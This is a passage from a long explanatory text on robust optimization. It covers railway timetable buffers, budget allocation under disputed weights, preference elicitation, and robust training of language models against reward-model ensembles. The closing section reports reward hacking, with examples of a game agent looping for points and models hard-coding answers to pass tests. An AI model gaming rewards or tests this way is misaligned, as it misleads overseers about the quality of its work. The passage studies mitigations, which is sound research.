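With a cap of 5 percent, light robustness left 4 percent more delay than the benchmark and took about one three-thousandth of the time. With a cap of 20 percent, it left 15 percent more delay, and on the line with the most trains it did worse than the slim model with equal weights. Fischetti and colleagues explain that once the cap allows more buffer than the protection levels require, the model doesn't specify where the extra should go, and the solver distributes it unpredictably.

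The weights made a larger difference than the scenarios. The slim model with equal weights spread the buffer almost evenly and left 11 percent more delay than the benchmark at a cap of 5 percent. Adding buffer in proportion to running time, as railways often do, gave similar results on the line shown. The benchmark put its buffers much earlier, on average about 16 percent of the way along the journey.

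Keeping the order of the trains added little delay. When they let light robustness change the order as well, the delay fell by at most 4.3 percent. They expect the order may matter more on networks than on single lines.

### A German region with connections

A delay on a single line mostly affects the passengers on board, but on a network it can also make them miss a connection. *Computing Delay Resistant Railway Timetables* (Liebchen, Schachtebeck and colleagues, 2007) extended light robustness to this case with Deutsche Bahn data for the Harz region. The model has 30 pairs of lines and 182 important connections. All the lines run every two hours, so a missed connection means a two-hour delay.

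They fixed driving times at 107 percent of the technical minimum, so the extra protection had to come mainly from longer connections. Instead of capping the nominal cost, they added the expected delay from missed connections to it, with a weight for how much worse a minute of delay is than a minute of planned travel. They tried weights of 1.5, 2 and 5 with three assumptions about how late trains run:

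- Type A: 80 percent of trains are on time, and none is more than 20 minutes late.
- Type B: 75 percent are on time, but none is more than 15 minutes late.
- Type C: 80 percent are on time, but a train may be up to 40 minutes late.

This gave nine timetables and a nominal one. They tested all ten in 68 random delay scenarios, solving each scenario once with dispatchers making the best possible decisions about which trains wait for late passengers and once with no train waiting. The table shows the nominal timetable and four of the others. In the last two columns, 100 stands for the number of passengers who miss a connection with the nominal timetable and the best dispatching.

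| Assumed delays and weight | Price of robustness | Missed connections, best dispatching | Missed connections, no waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal timetable | 0 | 100 | 218 |
| Type A, weight 1.5 | 1 percent | 84 | 174 |
| Type B, weight 2 | 3 percent | 67 | 156 |
| Type B, weight 5 | 6 percent | 55 | 121 |
| Type C, weight 5 | 11 percent | 49 | 105 |

The nominal cost counts only planned time beyond the minimum, so an increase of 3 percent adds less than 3 percent to a whole journey. At that increase, the type B timetable with weight 2 cut missed connections by a third in the simulation. Liebchen, Schachtebeck and colleagues write that it halves them, but the figure that nearly halves is the model's delay penalty. They conclude that the gain outweighs the extra planned time if planners count a minute of delay as at least about 1.5 minutes of planned travel.

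Buffers worked better against short delays than against long ones. With a weight of 1.5 or 2, the price of robustness was no higher for the type C timetables than for the others, because protecting a connection against a train that may be 40 minutes late is rarely worth the wait. Only a weight of 5 made that protection worthwhile, and the resulting timetable had the highest price of robustness.

The last two columns also show that good dispatching can replace buffers. The most protected timetable without any waiting misses about as many connections as the nominal timetable with the best dispatching. Combining the most protected timetable with the best dispatching halves the number again.

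### Choosing a safe route

Passengers can also plan for delays by choosing a route with safer changes. *The price of strict and light robustness in timetable information* by Goerigk, Schmidt and colleagues (2014) examines how much longer such routes take than the fastest ones, using the German train schedule for 2011. A strictly robust route uses only changes that never fail in any of the expected delay scenarios. Finding all such changes is computationally hard in general, so the researchers developed a fast method that finds a large share of them.

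Strict robustness proved too conservative here as well. Light robustness could give most passengers a modest guarantee for a reasonable amount of extra travel time. Suppose the fastest route takes three hours and includes a six-minute change, but the feeder train is sometimes seven minutes late. If the next connecting train leaves an hour later, the strict route takes four hours because the passenger might otherwise miss the connection by a minute. With a 15-minute cap on extra travel time, the passenger would choose the safest route that takes at most three and a quarter hours.

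### Recoverable robustness

Dispatchers repair timetables every day by letting trains run late or cancelling connections. Liebchen, Lübbecke and colleagues build this into the plan. A plan is recovery-robust if limited means can repair it in every scenario in the set. For linear problems, the formulation is

minimize c·x subject to A₀x ≥ b₀ and, for every (A, b) in S, there is a y with Ax + Ây ≥ b and d·y ≤ D.

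The plan x has to work for the nominal data A₀ and b₀. S is the set of scenarios, y is the repair, the matrix Â describes what a repair can do, d is the weight on the repair, and D is the recovery budget. The repair is a wait-and-see decision, like a later order in the warehouse, but the planner also has to limit how much repair a plan may need. If D is hard to choose, the planner can add it to the objective with a weight, so that the solver balances planned travel time against repairs.

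In a timetable, the repair is the actual time of each event on the day. No train may leave before its published time, and the total lateness of arriving passengers must stay within the budget. If all the passengers on the ten-section train travel to the last stop, a 5-minute buffer on the last section is enough for everyone to arrive on time. The journey then takes 205 minutes, compared with 250 in the strict timetable for the same set of delays. If passengers get off at every stop and the budget is 10 minutes of lateness summed over the ten stops, a 1-minute buffer on each section is enough and the journey takes 210 minutes.

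As in the power plant model, the worst case is always at a corner of the set. If the delays add up to at most Δ, the corners that matter are those where one activity has the whole delay, so the solver needs one copy of the repair problem for each activity. If two of 1,000 activities can be late at once, it needs 499,500 copies, so this approach is practical only when few delays coincide.

Light robustness can't use such limits. In Goerigk and Schöbel's formulation, it gives the same timetable whether one activity or all of them may be late. They found that the best kind of robustness for a timetable depends on the type of disturbance. They also proposed measuring repairs by the distance between the published timetable and the one that would have been best for the day's delays. To keep this distance small, the planner draws some delay scenarios, finds the best timetable for each and averages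 the timetables. The average always allows enough time on a day without delays, because each of the timetables does.

Liebchen, Lübbecke and colleagues point out a weakness in their own model when dispatchers can cancel connections. Like the two-stage power plant model, it assumes that all the day's delays are known before the repair is chosen. This assumption is harmless if delays only pass from train to train, since running each train as early as possible is then always best.

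One remedy restricts dispatchers to fixed waiting rules and chooses those rules together with the timetable. Suppose local trains wait up to 7 minutes for each other, but a high-speed train waits only 2 minutes for a local one. Passengers change from local train A to local train B, and then to the high-speed train. If B waits 7 minutes for A, its passengers miss the high-speed train unless the timetable leaves at least 5 minutes of buffer at that change. A planner who sets buffers and waiting rules separately can easily overlook this.

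Many railways repeat the same timetable every hour or two, but delays don't follow that pattern, which makes it harder to plan how to repair the timetable. *Recoverable Robust Periodic Timetabling in Public Transport* (Grafe, 2024) applies recoverable robustness to such timetables.

Researchers have also tried the method on assigning trains to platforms at Palermo's central station. The nominal plan placed as many trains as possible and used a rule of thumb to keep trains on conflicting paths apart. The recovery-robust plan replaced that rule with a limit on the delay that spreads from train to train, and minimized that limit. In seven time windows over the day, it placed just as many trains and cut the largest spreading delay by 14 to 35 percent. In the window from 7:30 to 9:00, for example, this delay fell from 729 to 579 minutes. This was possible because many assignments place the same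 number of trains, and only some of them let delays spread easily. Computing time rose from at most 11 seconds to between 18 seconds and 64 minutes.

### Soft robustness and robust satisficing

Ben-Tal, Bertsimas and Brown proposed soft robustness, in which the guarantee weakens gradually instead of ending at the edge of the uncertainty set. The planner chooses a family of sets U(ε) that grow with ε. When the data lie in U(ε), a constraint may fall short by at most ε, so it must hold in full in the smallest set, U(0). They developed the idea for uncertain probability distributions, but it can also be applied to running times.

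Suppose the train can lose up to 5 minutes on each of the ten sections, or 50 in total, and only the last arrival counts. The planner wants the train to be on time if it loses no more than 5 minutes, and each further minute lost may add at most 0.8 minutes of lateness. In the hardest case, the train loses 50 minutes and may arrive 36 minutes late, so it needs 14 minutes of buffer. It would need only 5 if the planner allowed a full minute of lateness for each further minute lost, and the strict timetable's 50 if the planner allowed no lateness at all.

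Robust satisficing, the approach by Long, Sim and Zhou used in RSOME's cargo example, needs a target instead of a set size. If the target is a journey of at most 210 minutes, the solver minimizes k, the largest ratio of the final delay to the minutes lost on the way. With 10 minutes of buffer, the worst case is again a loss of 50 minutes, which makes the train 40 minutes late, so k is 0.8. For a loss of 20 minutes, the guarantee therefore allows a delay of 16 minutes, although the train would be only 10 minutes late.

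The planner still needs to know the maximum delay on each section. Without that limit, k would be 1 no matter how much buffer the timetable had, because buffer makes little difference when delays are very long.

### Has the planner given up the guarantee?

The objection is most serious for light robustness. A strict timetable is guaranteed to absorb a specified set of delays, while a light one is guaranteed only to work without delays and to keep its nominal cost below the cap. In the ten-section example, the planner knows from the solver's output that 40 of the 50 minutes of protection are missing, but can find out how often the train will be late only by testing the timetable.

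The reply is that a guarantee is useless if it requires a timetable that nobody can publish. Even a strict guarantee covers only the set of events that planners choose, and they usually leave out unlikely ones. Liebchen, Lübbecke and colleagues say that a published timetable shouldn't prepare for major disruptions. Managers can also judge a cap on lost profit more easily than a budget of uncertainty or the radius of an ellipsoid.

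Whether the reply succeeds depends on what happens when the protection isn't enough. A late train annoys passengers, but a chemical plant can't use material it doesn't have. Light robustness also keeps the minimum distances between trains, which dispatchers maintain when trains run late.

The objection largely doesn't apply to recoverable robustness, which still covers every delay in the set, with a guarantee measured in minutes of lateness. That guarantee is only as reliable as the model of the repairs. Soft robustness and robust satisficing also keep a guarantee, which limits how fast lateness can grow.

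To judge whether a loss of profit is worthwhile, a manager also needs to know how much it would reduce delays. On one of the Italian lines, giving up 10 percent of the profit allowed only about 2.2 percent of extra buffer time, but the benchmark model used it to cut delays by 17 percent. Light robustness can calculate timetables for a range of caps on lost profit in under a minute, and a simulation can then estimate the delay for each.

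These estimates depend on the simulated delays. Fischetti and colleagues had no detailed data on where trains lose time, so they spread each train's delay over its sections roughly in proportion to section length. This assumption favours early buffers. If most delays come from single incidents, as in the ten-section example, the same early buffers could do worse than evenly spread ones.

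## Sharing public money when the weights on goals are disputed

Railway planners had to decide how much worse a minute of delay is than a minute of planned travel, and no measurement could settle that. A government dividing a budget faces the same question about goals such as saving lives, protecting property and keeping traffic moving. The usual method is to give each goal a weight and fund the plan with the highest weighted total, so the choice depends on weights that people dispute. Liu, Küçükyavuz and Noyan (2015), in *Robust Multicriteria Risk-Averse Stochastic Programming Models*, point out that even one expert's weights can vary widely with the method of asking, and that agreeing on one set of weights is harder still for a panel of experts.

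### The worst weights for each plan

Robust optimization can treat these weights as the uncertain data. Let Gⱼ(x) be the score of plan x on goal j, and let cⱼ be the weight on that goal. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. If C is the set of weightings that the planner considers defensible, the robust plan solves

maximize over x in X [ min over c in C of c₁G₁(x) + … + c_dG_d(x) ].

Hu and Mehrotra developed this model for panels of experts in *Robust and Stochastically Weighted Multiobjective Optimization Models and Reformulations*. Sets of reward functions for AI systems have the same form.

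Suppose plan A scores 10 on the first goal and 0 on the second, plan B scores 0 and 10, and plan C scores 4 and 4. The best estimate is that the goals count equally, but each weight may be up to r away from one half.

| Plan | Scores on the two goals | Equal weights | Worst case, r = 0.05 | Worst case, r = 0.1 | Worst case, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 0 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 0 and 10 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
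| C | 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Plan A does worst when its strong goal has the lowest weight, one half minus r, so its guaranteed score is 5 − 10r. Once r passes 0.1, this falls below C's score of 4, and C becomes the robust choice. At the estimated weights, A scores 5 and C scores 4, so the price of robustness is 20 percent. It stays at 20 percent however large r becomes, because C's score doesn't depend on the weights.

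To find a plan's worst-case score, the planner only has to check the corners of the set. A fixed plan's total score is linear in the weights, and any weighting in the set is a mix of the corners. The plan's score at that weighting is therefore the same mix of its scores at the corners, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. In the example, the corners are the two weightings that put one half minus r on one goal and one half plus r on the other.

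If officials agree only on the ranking of four goals, there are just four corners, which put all the weight on the first goal, half on each of the first two, a third on each of the first three, and a quarter on each of the four. A ranking can be enough to guard against the worst case without lowering the score. If everyone agrees that the first goal matters at least as much as the second, plan A scores 10 at one corner and 5 at the other, so it guarantees 5 and beats C.

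Other sets have too many corners to list. With 20 goals whose weights may each move the same small distance from 1/20, there are 184,756. The duality step from the cargo problem removes the need to list them. Suppose the set contains all weightings with Bc ≥ b, and write g for the plan's scores. Choose any number s and any nonnegative numbers y such that (Bᵀy)ⱼ + s ≤ gⱼ for every goal j. Then

c·g ≥ c·(Bᵀy) + s = y·(Bc) + s ≥ b·y + s,

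so b·y + s is a floor under the plan's score for every weighting in the set. As with the cargo planner's ceiling, the best floor equals the worst case, so the solver can choose the plan and the floor together:

maximize b·y + s subject to (Bᵀy)ⱼ + s ≤ Gⱼ(x) for every goal j, with y ≥ 0 and x in X.

This is a linear program if the scores are linear in x and linear constraints define X. When the only limits on the weights are minimums, a plan's guaranteed score is its lowest score plus, for each goal, the goal's minimum weight times the amount by which the plan's score on that goal exceeds its lowest score. With minimum weights of 0.3, plan A's guaranteed score is 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.

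### Dividing the money

If A and B produce results in proportion to the money they receive, the planner can give half to each. The scores are then 5 and 5, so the total is 5 for every weighting and the price of robustness is zero. There was a price in the first version of the example because the planner had to fund a single plan in full. Many public projects, such as bridges, have the same restriction.

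In the indivisible version, nobody who has settled on a weighting would put the robust choice, C, first, because either A or B scores at least 5 under any weighting. C can also lose a vote against either plan. Suppose committee members' weights on the first goal are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7. A beats C for everyone whose weight is above 0.4, which is three quarters of the committee, and B beats C for three quarters too. The argument for C is that every member values it at 4, while A is worth only 3 to its strongest opponents. This gives a planner a reason to choose C if they want to limit the harm to the worst-off member rather than follow the majority.

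When the money is divisible and the scores are linear, this conflict with everyone's own ranking disappears, because by the minimax theorem the robust plan is also a best plan for at least one weighting in the set. In the example, the even split is among the best plans for equal weights.

### When the results are uncertain too

A plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan does better on one goal without doing worse on another. Liu and colleagues show that a robust plan is always Pareto optimal if every weighting in the set gives every goal a positive weight. If a weight can be zero, the solver may return a plan that is not Pareto optimal. For example, a plan that scores 4 and 9 is better than C, but both guarantee 4 if either goal can have zero weight. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 on each goal raises the better plan's guarantee to 4.5.

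This becomes harder when the scores themselves are uncertain. One approach takes the worst case of each goal separately, but Schmidt, Schöbel and Thom (2018) warn that the combined result may be far from anything that can happen. Suppose a water project scores 10 and 2 on two goals in a wet year and 2 and 10 in a dry year, while a smaller project always scores 3 on both. The water project's worst case is 2 on each goal, so the smaller project looks better on both. But with equal weights, the water project averages 6 every year and the smaller one averages 3.

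*Minmax robustness for multi-objective optimization problems* (Ehrgott, Ide and Schöbel, 2014) compares the whole sets of possible results instead. One plan displaces another only if each of its possible results is at least as good, on every goal, as some possible result of the other. The smaller project's 3 and 3 is worse on one goal than either 10 and 2 or 2 and 10, so the water project stays on the list. Bokrantz and Fredriksson (2013) extend this concept, which they call robust Pareto efficiency, to cases where the same uncertainty affects all the goals at once.

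These concepts usually leave several plans, and weights are one way to choose among them. In the water example, the larger project guarantees 6 − 8r when each weight may differ from one half by up to r, so its guarantee is higher than the smaller project's until r reaches 0.375.

*The price of multiobjective robustness* (Schöbel and Zhou-Kangas, 2021) defines a price of robustness that needs no weights on the goals. It is the largest loss on any single goal from moving to the nearest robust plan. The paper gives an example with three plans and two costs.

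| Plan | Costs if the estimates are right | Worst-case costs |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 and 3 | 10 and 10 |
| Second | 3.5 and 4 | 8 and 8 |
| Third | 5 and 3.5 | 6 and 6 |

Only the third plan is robust, and moving to it from the first raises the estimated costs by 2 and 0.5, so the price is 2. Light robustness, the method from railway timetabling, also applies here. The planner picks the second plan if it accepts an increase of 1 in each estimated cost, and the third if it accepts an increase of 2.

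### Homeland security money for ten American cities

Through the Urban Areas Security Initiative, the U.S. Department of Homeland Security pays for preparedness in large cities. In *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), Willis, Morral and colleagues urged the department to use risk estimates that allow for differences in citizens' values as well as uncertainty about the risk itself.

Data in *Optimal Defensive Allocations* (Wang and Bier, 2012) show how much the values matter. The paper lists four measures for the ten urban areas with the highest expected losses from terrorism. The table gives the figures for four of these areas as percentages of the ten-area total.

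| Urban area | Expected property loss | Population | Air departures | Bridge traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 57 | 18 | 12 | 16 |
| Chicago | 16 | 16 | 20 | 9 |
| Los Angeles | 5 | 19 | 14 | 9 |
| Boston | 3 | 7 | 6 | 18 |

Suppose each area received money in proportion to a weighted average of its four percentages. With equal weights, New York would get 26 percent of the money. If each weight could be between 0.15 and 0.35, New York's share could range from 21 to 31 percent. With no limits on the weights, it could range from 12 to 57 percent.

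Hu, Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra (2011), in *Risk-adjusted budget allocation models with application in homeland security*, applied the robust weighted sum to ten urban areas. Their four goals were to limit property losses, fatalities, and disruption to air departures and bridge traffic. Since attacks are random, they replaced the full range of possible attacks with a sample of scenarios, as in the dispatch problem. They also added a risk condition based on stochastic dominance over two benchmarks, the government's actual allocation and one proposed by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. One uncertain result dominates another in this sense if every risk-averse person would prefer it.

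*New York City security may be underfunded* (2010), a Northwestern University press release, gives the main results of an analysis of budgets for the fiscal years 2005 to 2009 under several scenarios for the weights and the attacks. In 2009, New York received about 30 percent of the money that went to the ten areas. The models allocated it between 33 and 49 percent, or $15 million to $92 million more. They also allocated $10 million to $17 million more to Chicago and $27 million to $36 million less to Los Angeles. The other areas received roughly the same amounts as in the models' allocations.

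For each of these three cities, the change went in the same direction throughout the reported range, but New York's largest increase was six times its smallest. The working paper *Risk Adjusted Budget Allocation Models with Application in Homeland Security* (2010) reports that the government's allocation was consistent with the models in some settings. In others, the models produced allocations that were both less costly and less risky than the benchmarks. The study used only public data, and large attacks are too rare for anyone to check whether the proposed allocation would have reduced losses.

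The condition on risk can also be too strict, because there may be no allocation that dominates the benchmark for every weighting in the set. Hu and colleagues had to relax the condition for this reason, according to Liu and colleagues, who propose maximizing the average result in the worst α share of cases, under the least favourable weighting. For any single weighting, some plan always maximizes this average, so the planner needs no benchmark. The least favourable weighting is still at a corner of the set, but the duality step no longer produces a small linear program. If there are too many corners to list, the solver has to search for bad weightings in a loop, like the one that finds bad net loads for power plants.

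### Narrowing the set with questions

Officials who can't state their weights can often say which of two plans they prefer. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) uses such answers to shrink the set of possible weights before recommending a plan. It describes each plan as a list of attributes x and assumes that a person with weights u values it at u·x. If the person prefers x to y, the planner can discard every u for which u·(x − y) is negative.

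Suppose the planner knows nothing about the weights in the example, so the weight w on the first goal can be anything from 0 to 1. Plan C is then the robust choice and guarantees 4. The planner may ask one question.

- "A or B?" If the answer is A, w is at least 0.5 and A guarantees 5. If the answer is B, B guarantees 5.
- "A or C?" If the answer is C, w is at most 0.4 and B guarantees 6. If the answer is A, w is at least 0.4, and the best guarantee is still 4.

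The planner should ask the first question, because even the least helpful answer to it raises the guarantee to 5. Vayanos and colleagues choose all their questions this way. Earlier methods that also worked with sets of weights chose questions to shrink the set as much as possible, whether or not that improved the recommendation.

People sometimes give answers that don't match their values. Vayanos and colleagues allow for this with a budget of uncertainty. An answer favouring x over y means only that u·(x − y) is at least −ε, and the ε's for all the questions add up to at most Γ. In the example, answering "A" to the first question implies w ≥ 0.5 − Γ/20, so A guarantees 5 − Γ/2. If Γ is more than 2, the answer is too unreliable to justify giving up C.

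Bertsimas and O'Hair had earlier limited the number of wrong answers. Under that limit, a planner who asks one question and allows for one wrong answer learns nothing. Vayanos and colleagues consider their own version less conservative because it allows a wrong answer only when the two options are nearly equal in value.

To choose Γ for K questions, they assume that a person's judgement of each option has a normal error with standard deviation σ. Their formula is

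Γ = 2σ√K × erf⁻¹(2p − 1),

where p is the desired probability that the budget is large enough and erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function. For a p of 95 percent, Γ is about 2.33σ√K, or 7.4σ for ten questions. The formula lets errors on different questions cancel, but the ε's are never negative, so they can only add up. If the two options in every question differ in value by about σ, wrong answers use up 2.4σ of the budget on average over ten questions, well within the limit. Over 100 questions they use up 24σ, while the formula allows 23.3σ. This matters little in practice, because Vayanos and colleagues expect surveys of about ten questions to avoid tiring people.

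### Housing people in Los Angeles

Vayanos and colleagues developed the method with the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority in mind. More than 66,000 people were homeless in Los Angeles on any given night, and only 22,769 housing units had become available over the previous year. The agency has to weigh efficiency, such as minimizing returns to homelessness, against equity, such as giving the most help to those who need it most. Its policy-makers agreed that the existing way of matching people to housing was inadequate. For example, Black people returned to homelessness at almost twice the rate of White people.

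The researchers used historical data to generate candidate allocation policies that differ in fairness, efficiency and interpretability. The agency answers questions comparing pairs of policies, and the method then recommends one. The method can fix all the questions in advance, which suits paper questionnaires, or choose each question after seeing the previous answers, which gives better recommendations. As with the warehouse orders, the second version lets the planner wait for information, but here the planner's questions also determine what information arrives.

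Choosing the questions is computationally hard. With 20 policies there are 190 possible pairs, and ten questions with three possible answers each (prefer the first, prefer the second, or indifferent) allow 59,049 patterns of answers. Vayanos and colleagues prove that the planner can ignore "indifferent" when looking for the worst case, which leaves 1,024 patterns. For a questionnaire fixed in advance, they find the best questions with column-and-constraint generation, the method from the power plant problem. When each question can depend on earlier answers, they use a conservative approximation that re-solves the fixed problem after every answer.

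In tests on synthetic data, their method did better than existing ones on the recommendation's guaranteed value, worst-case regret and worst-case rank. The simulated people in these tests follow the assumed model of preferences, so the tests can't show how well that model fits real officials. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) uses the method to learn how real people, recruited on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, would prioritize COVID-19 patients.

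The answers may also not reflect the values of the people waiting for housing, whom the policy affects, because the questions go to the agency's policy-makers. The planner could include both groups' weights in the set, but the set might then stay wide however many questions the agency answers.

### Less cautious ways to use the set

After the last question, the planner still has to choose a plan for the weights that remain possible. Vayanos and colleagues also study worst-case regret, which many consider less conservative than the worst score. *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* (Weber, 2025) instead uses the ratio of a plan's score to the best score available under the same weights, because the size of a regret depends on the units.

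Suppose a clinic would save 10 lives and $1 million, a levee would save 2 lives and $2 million, and any weighting of lives against money is possible. The table shows each project's worst result under the three rules when the planner counts money both in millions of dollars and in units of $100,000.

| Rule | In $ millions: clinic | In $ millions: levee | In $100,000s: clinic | In $100,000s: levee |
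|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score (higher is better) | 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 1 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Lowest ratio (higher is better) | 50 percent | 20 percent | 50 percent | 20 percent |

Changing the units reverses the choice under the first two rules, but the clinic is chosen under the ratio rule in both cases. Weber proves that when all weightings are possible, an option's lowest ratio across them equals its lowest ratio on any single goal. The clinic achieves 100 percent of the best result for lives and 50 percent of the best result for money.

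Weber's method needs a default action with a positive score under every weighting, since a ratio to zero is meaningless. The planner can always get one by adding a constant to every score, but this changes the ratios, so the planner has to justify where each scale starts.

The choice of rule doesn't always matter. With plans A, B and C, all three rules switch to C when r passes 0.1.

In *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism in Robust Optimization*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the worst-case score but give less weight to extreme members of the set. To estimate how much people value different amounts of money, they ask them to choose between a riskier lottery and either a sure payment or a safer lottery. As in the housing case, each answer narrows the set of possible value functions. Their best estimate is the analytic centre of the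 remaining set, a point well away from all its boundaries, and the planner can adjust the amount of protection against deviations from it. The protection can differ by direction, because the centre may be closer to one side of the set than to another.

A simplified version of this idea works for the three plans. Suppose the answers leave w between 0.3 and 0.9, so the centre is 0.6. A scores 6 at the centre but only 3 at worst, so a planner who protects against the whole set chooses C. If the planner protects against only a fraction θ of the distance from the centre to the boundary, A's worst score is 6 − 3θ, and A remains the better choice until θ reaches two thirds. The planner now has to choose only θ, but the answers don't determine it.

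## Training AI systems against a set of reward functions

The Los Angeles housing agency stated its values by choosing between pairs of policies. Developers of language models collect the same kind of answers on a far larger scale. People compare two responses to a prompt, and the developers fit a reward model, a learned function that scores the system's outputs and stands in for what people want. If r is that function, the usual model assumes that people prefer response a to response b with probability

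1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))),

so a lead of one point means that 73 percent prefer a. The developers then use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to make high-scoring responses more likely. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing actions or responses.

Training against a single reward model treats the best estimate as exact, as a nominal plan does. This can lead to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its reward model but does worse at what people wanted. One system trained on a racing game drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Some language models have passed a programmer's tests by hard-coding the answers.

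Reward models contain errors partly because people disagree. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) asked trained experts and outside annotators to judge the same 209 pairs of responses, and the two groups agreed on 70 percent of them. But errors would remain even if the annotators were perfect. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses, Yan and colleagues compared the right response to each prompt with only two of the wrong ones. The scores of the other five responses then depended on how the reward model generalized, and both the reward model and the policy trained on it ended up far from optimal. Like a portfolio optimizer, training favours the options with the highest estimates, which are often overestimates.

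### Taking the lowest of several scores

A simple uncertainty set is an ensemble of a few reward models trained for the same task. The policy learns from the lowest score any of them gives to each response.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tested this on small language models in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*. They trained the policy with a reward model of 1.3 billion parameters and used a larger one, with 6.7 billion, as a stand-in for the true judgement. With a single reward model, the larger model's score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Training on the lowest of three reward models' scores largely prevented the fall. Because separate models take a lot of compute to train and memory to store, the team also tried one shared network with three small output layers, called heads, which did about as well as three separate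 models.

Eisenstein and colleagues had already found in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". According to Ahmed and colleagues, earlier work also found no gain from increasing the ensemble from three members to four or five.

The reason is that models trained alike make the same mistakes. Suppose the annotators tended to prefer long answers, so every reward model overrates a padded answer by 2 points. Each model also has its own independent error, with a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, the lowest of three scores is still 1.6 points too high, the lowest of five is 1.4 points too high, and the lowest of fifty is 0.9 points too high. The ensemble protects against errors on which its members differ, but the uncertainty set has no width in the direction of the error they share, and training exploits that shared error.

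Ensembles work better when their members are more varied. Eisenstein and colleagues found an improvement when the members went through pretraining, the long first stage of learning from text, separately and from different random starting points. Gleave and Irving had found in 2022 that disagreement among heads on a shared network is a poor indicator of how wrong the scores are, though Ahmed and colleagues suspect that this result is due to the summarization tasks in that study. Even separate pretraining can't remove a bias in the comparisons if all the members learn from the same comparisons. Yan and colleagues suggest adding reward models trained on other data, as well as scores from other companies' models.

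Taking each response's lowest score across models can also make the set too large. Suppose one reward model gives two responses scores of 2 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 2. A policy that gives each response half the time averages 1 under either model. But each response's lowest score is 0, so the policy gets 0. This assumes that both responses can get their lowest scores at once, which is the same assumption the box makes about crates.

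### Mixing the nominal score with the worst one

Yan and colleagues worried that training only against the worst case would produce mediocre systems. They therefore combined it with the nominal score:

maximize λJ(r̂) + (1 − λ) × [ min over r in R of J(r) ].

Here r̂ is the nominal reward model, R is the ensemble, and J(r) is the average score under r minus a penalty for moving away from the initial language model. The weight λ ranges from 0 (pure worst-case training) to 1 (ordinary training).

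The weight λ also sets the size of the uncertainty set. J uses plain averages of the scores and the same penalty for every r, so the objective equals the lowest value of J(λr̂ + (1 − λ)r) over the ensemble. This is worst-case training against a smaller set, with every member moved a fraction λ of the way towards the nominal model.

Suppose four reward models score a detailed answer at 3 and a fifth scores it at −1, while all five score a bland answer at 1. The mixed objective gives weight λ to the nominal score, which is 3 for the detailed answer, and 1 − λ to the lowest score. The detailed answer is then worth 3λ − (1 − λ) = 4λ − 1 and the bland one is worth 1, so the system learns to give the bland answer whenever λ is below one half. This caution is useful if the fifth model's low score reflects a real flaw, but if that score is wrong, users get worse answers.

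In the experiments, the set consisted of five heads on one shared network, each trained on a random fifth of the data. Each head produced a mean score and a standard deviation, and the nominal score came from the head with the smallest standard deviation. Yan and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with six values of λ and tested it on 16 benchmarks. The table shows the average over the 15 benchmarks scored by accuracy, and separately the result for one of them, the school mathematics test GSM8K.

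| λ | Average accuracy, 200 steps | Average accuracy, 800 steps | GSM8K, 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.8 percent | 62.8 percent | 33.2 percent |
| 0 (worst case only) | 63.1 percent | 64.0 percent | 35.7 percent |
| 0.2 | 63.1 percent | 64.0 percent | 35.7 percent |
| 0.4 | 63.4 percent | 64.1 percent | 36.2 percent |
| 0.6 | 63.6 percent | 63.9 percent | 36.4 percent |
| 0.8 | 63.2 percent | 63.7 percent | 33.9 percent |
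| 1 (ordinary training) | 62.8 percent | 63.0 percent | 31.5 percent |

Ordinary training came last after both 200 and 800 steps, and on GSM8K it left the model worse than before training. Training only against the worst case scored about half a point lower than the best mixture after 200 steps. This difference had almost disappeared after 800 steps, so the results hardly support the concern that worst-case training is too cautious. The differences between neighbouring values of λ are small, and the accuracies are reported without error ranges.

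Protection didn't help on every benchmark. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy after 800 steps was 63.5 percent with λ at either 0.4 or 0.6 and 63.6 percent with ordinary training, although Yan and colleagues write that the mixtures limited the decline. The benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, while the reward model was supposed to measure which responses people prefer, so higher accuracy is only indirect evidence of less reward hacking.

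Yan and colleagues explain the gain by arguing that scores that are too high do more damage than scores that are too low. A prompt usually has several good answers, so a system that misses one can find another, but training reinforces a bad answer that is scored too high. On 12 benchmarks, training on the lowest of the five scores gave better results than training on the highest. The highest did better on three, and the two tied on one.

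They also replaced the scores with random numbers for 200 steps. Performance fell most with a single random score, less with the lowest of several, and least with a constant score. They conclude that taking the minimum steadies training because it narrows the range of scores. But averaging narrows it more. The lowest of five independent random scores has a standard deviation 33 percent smaller than a single score's, and the average of five has one 55 percent smaller. Training on the average still did worse in their tests than training on the minimum, so narrowing can't be the whole explanation.

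### Every reward that correlates with the proxy

An ensemble contains only the errors its members make. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead define the uncertainty set by a condition. They start from a proxy reward, the imperfect score available for training, and a reference policy, an existing way of behaving used as the baseline. They follow Laidlaw and colleagues' 2025 definition of reward hacking, in which training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

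The set contains every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is r, measured on the situations and actions that the reference policy visits. The set grows as r falls, because a low r admits rewards that have little to do with the proxy. The method then searches for the policy with the highest average reward under the worst reward function in the set.

This problem has an exact solution. Rescale the proxy P and every candidate reward R so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Any R in the set then has the form

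R = rP + √(1 − r²) × Z,

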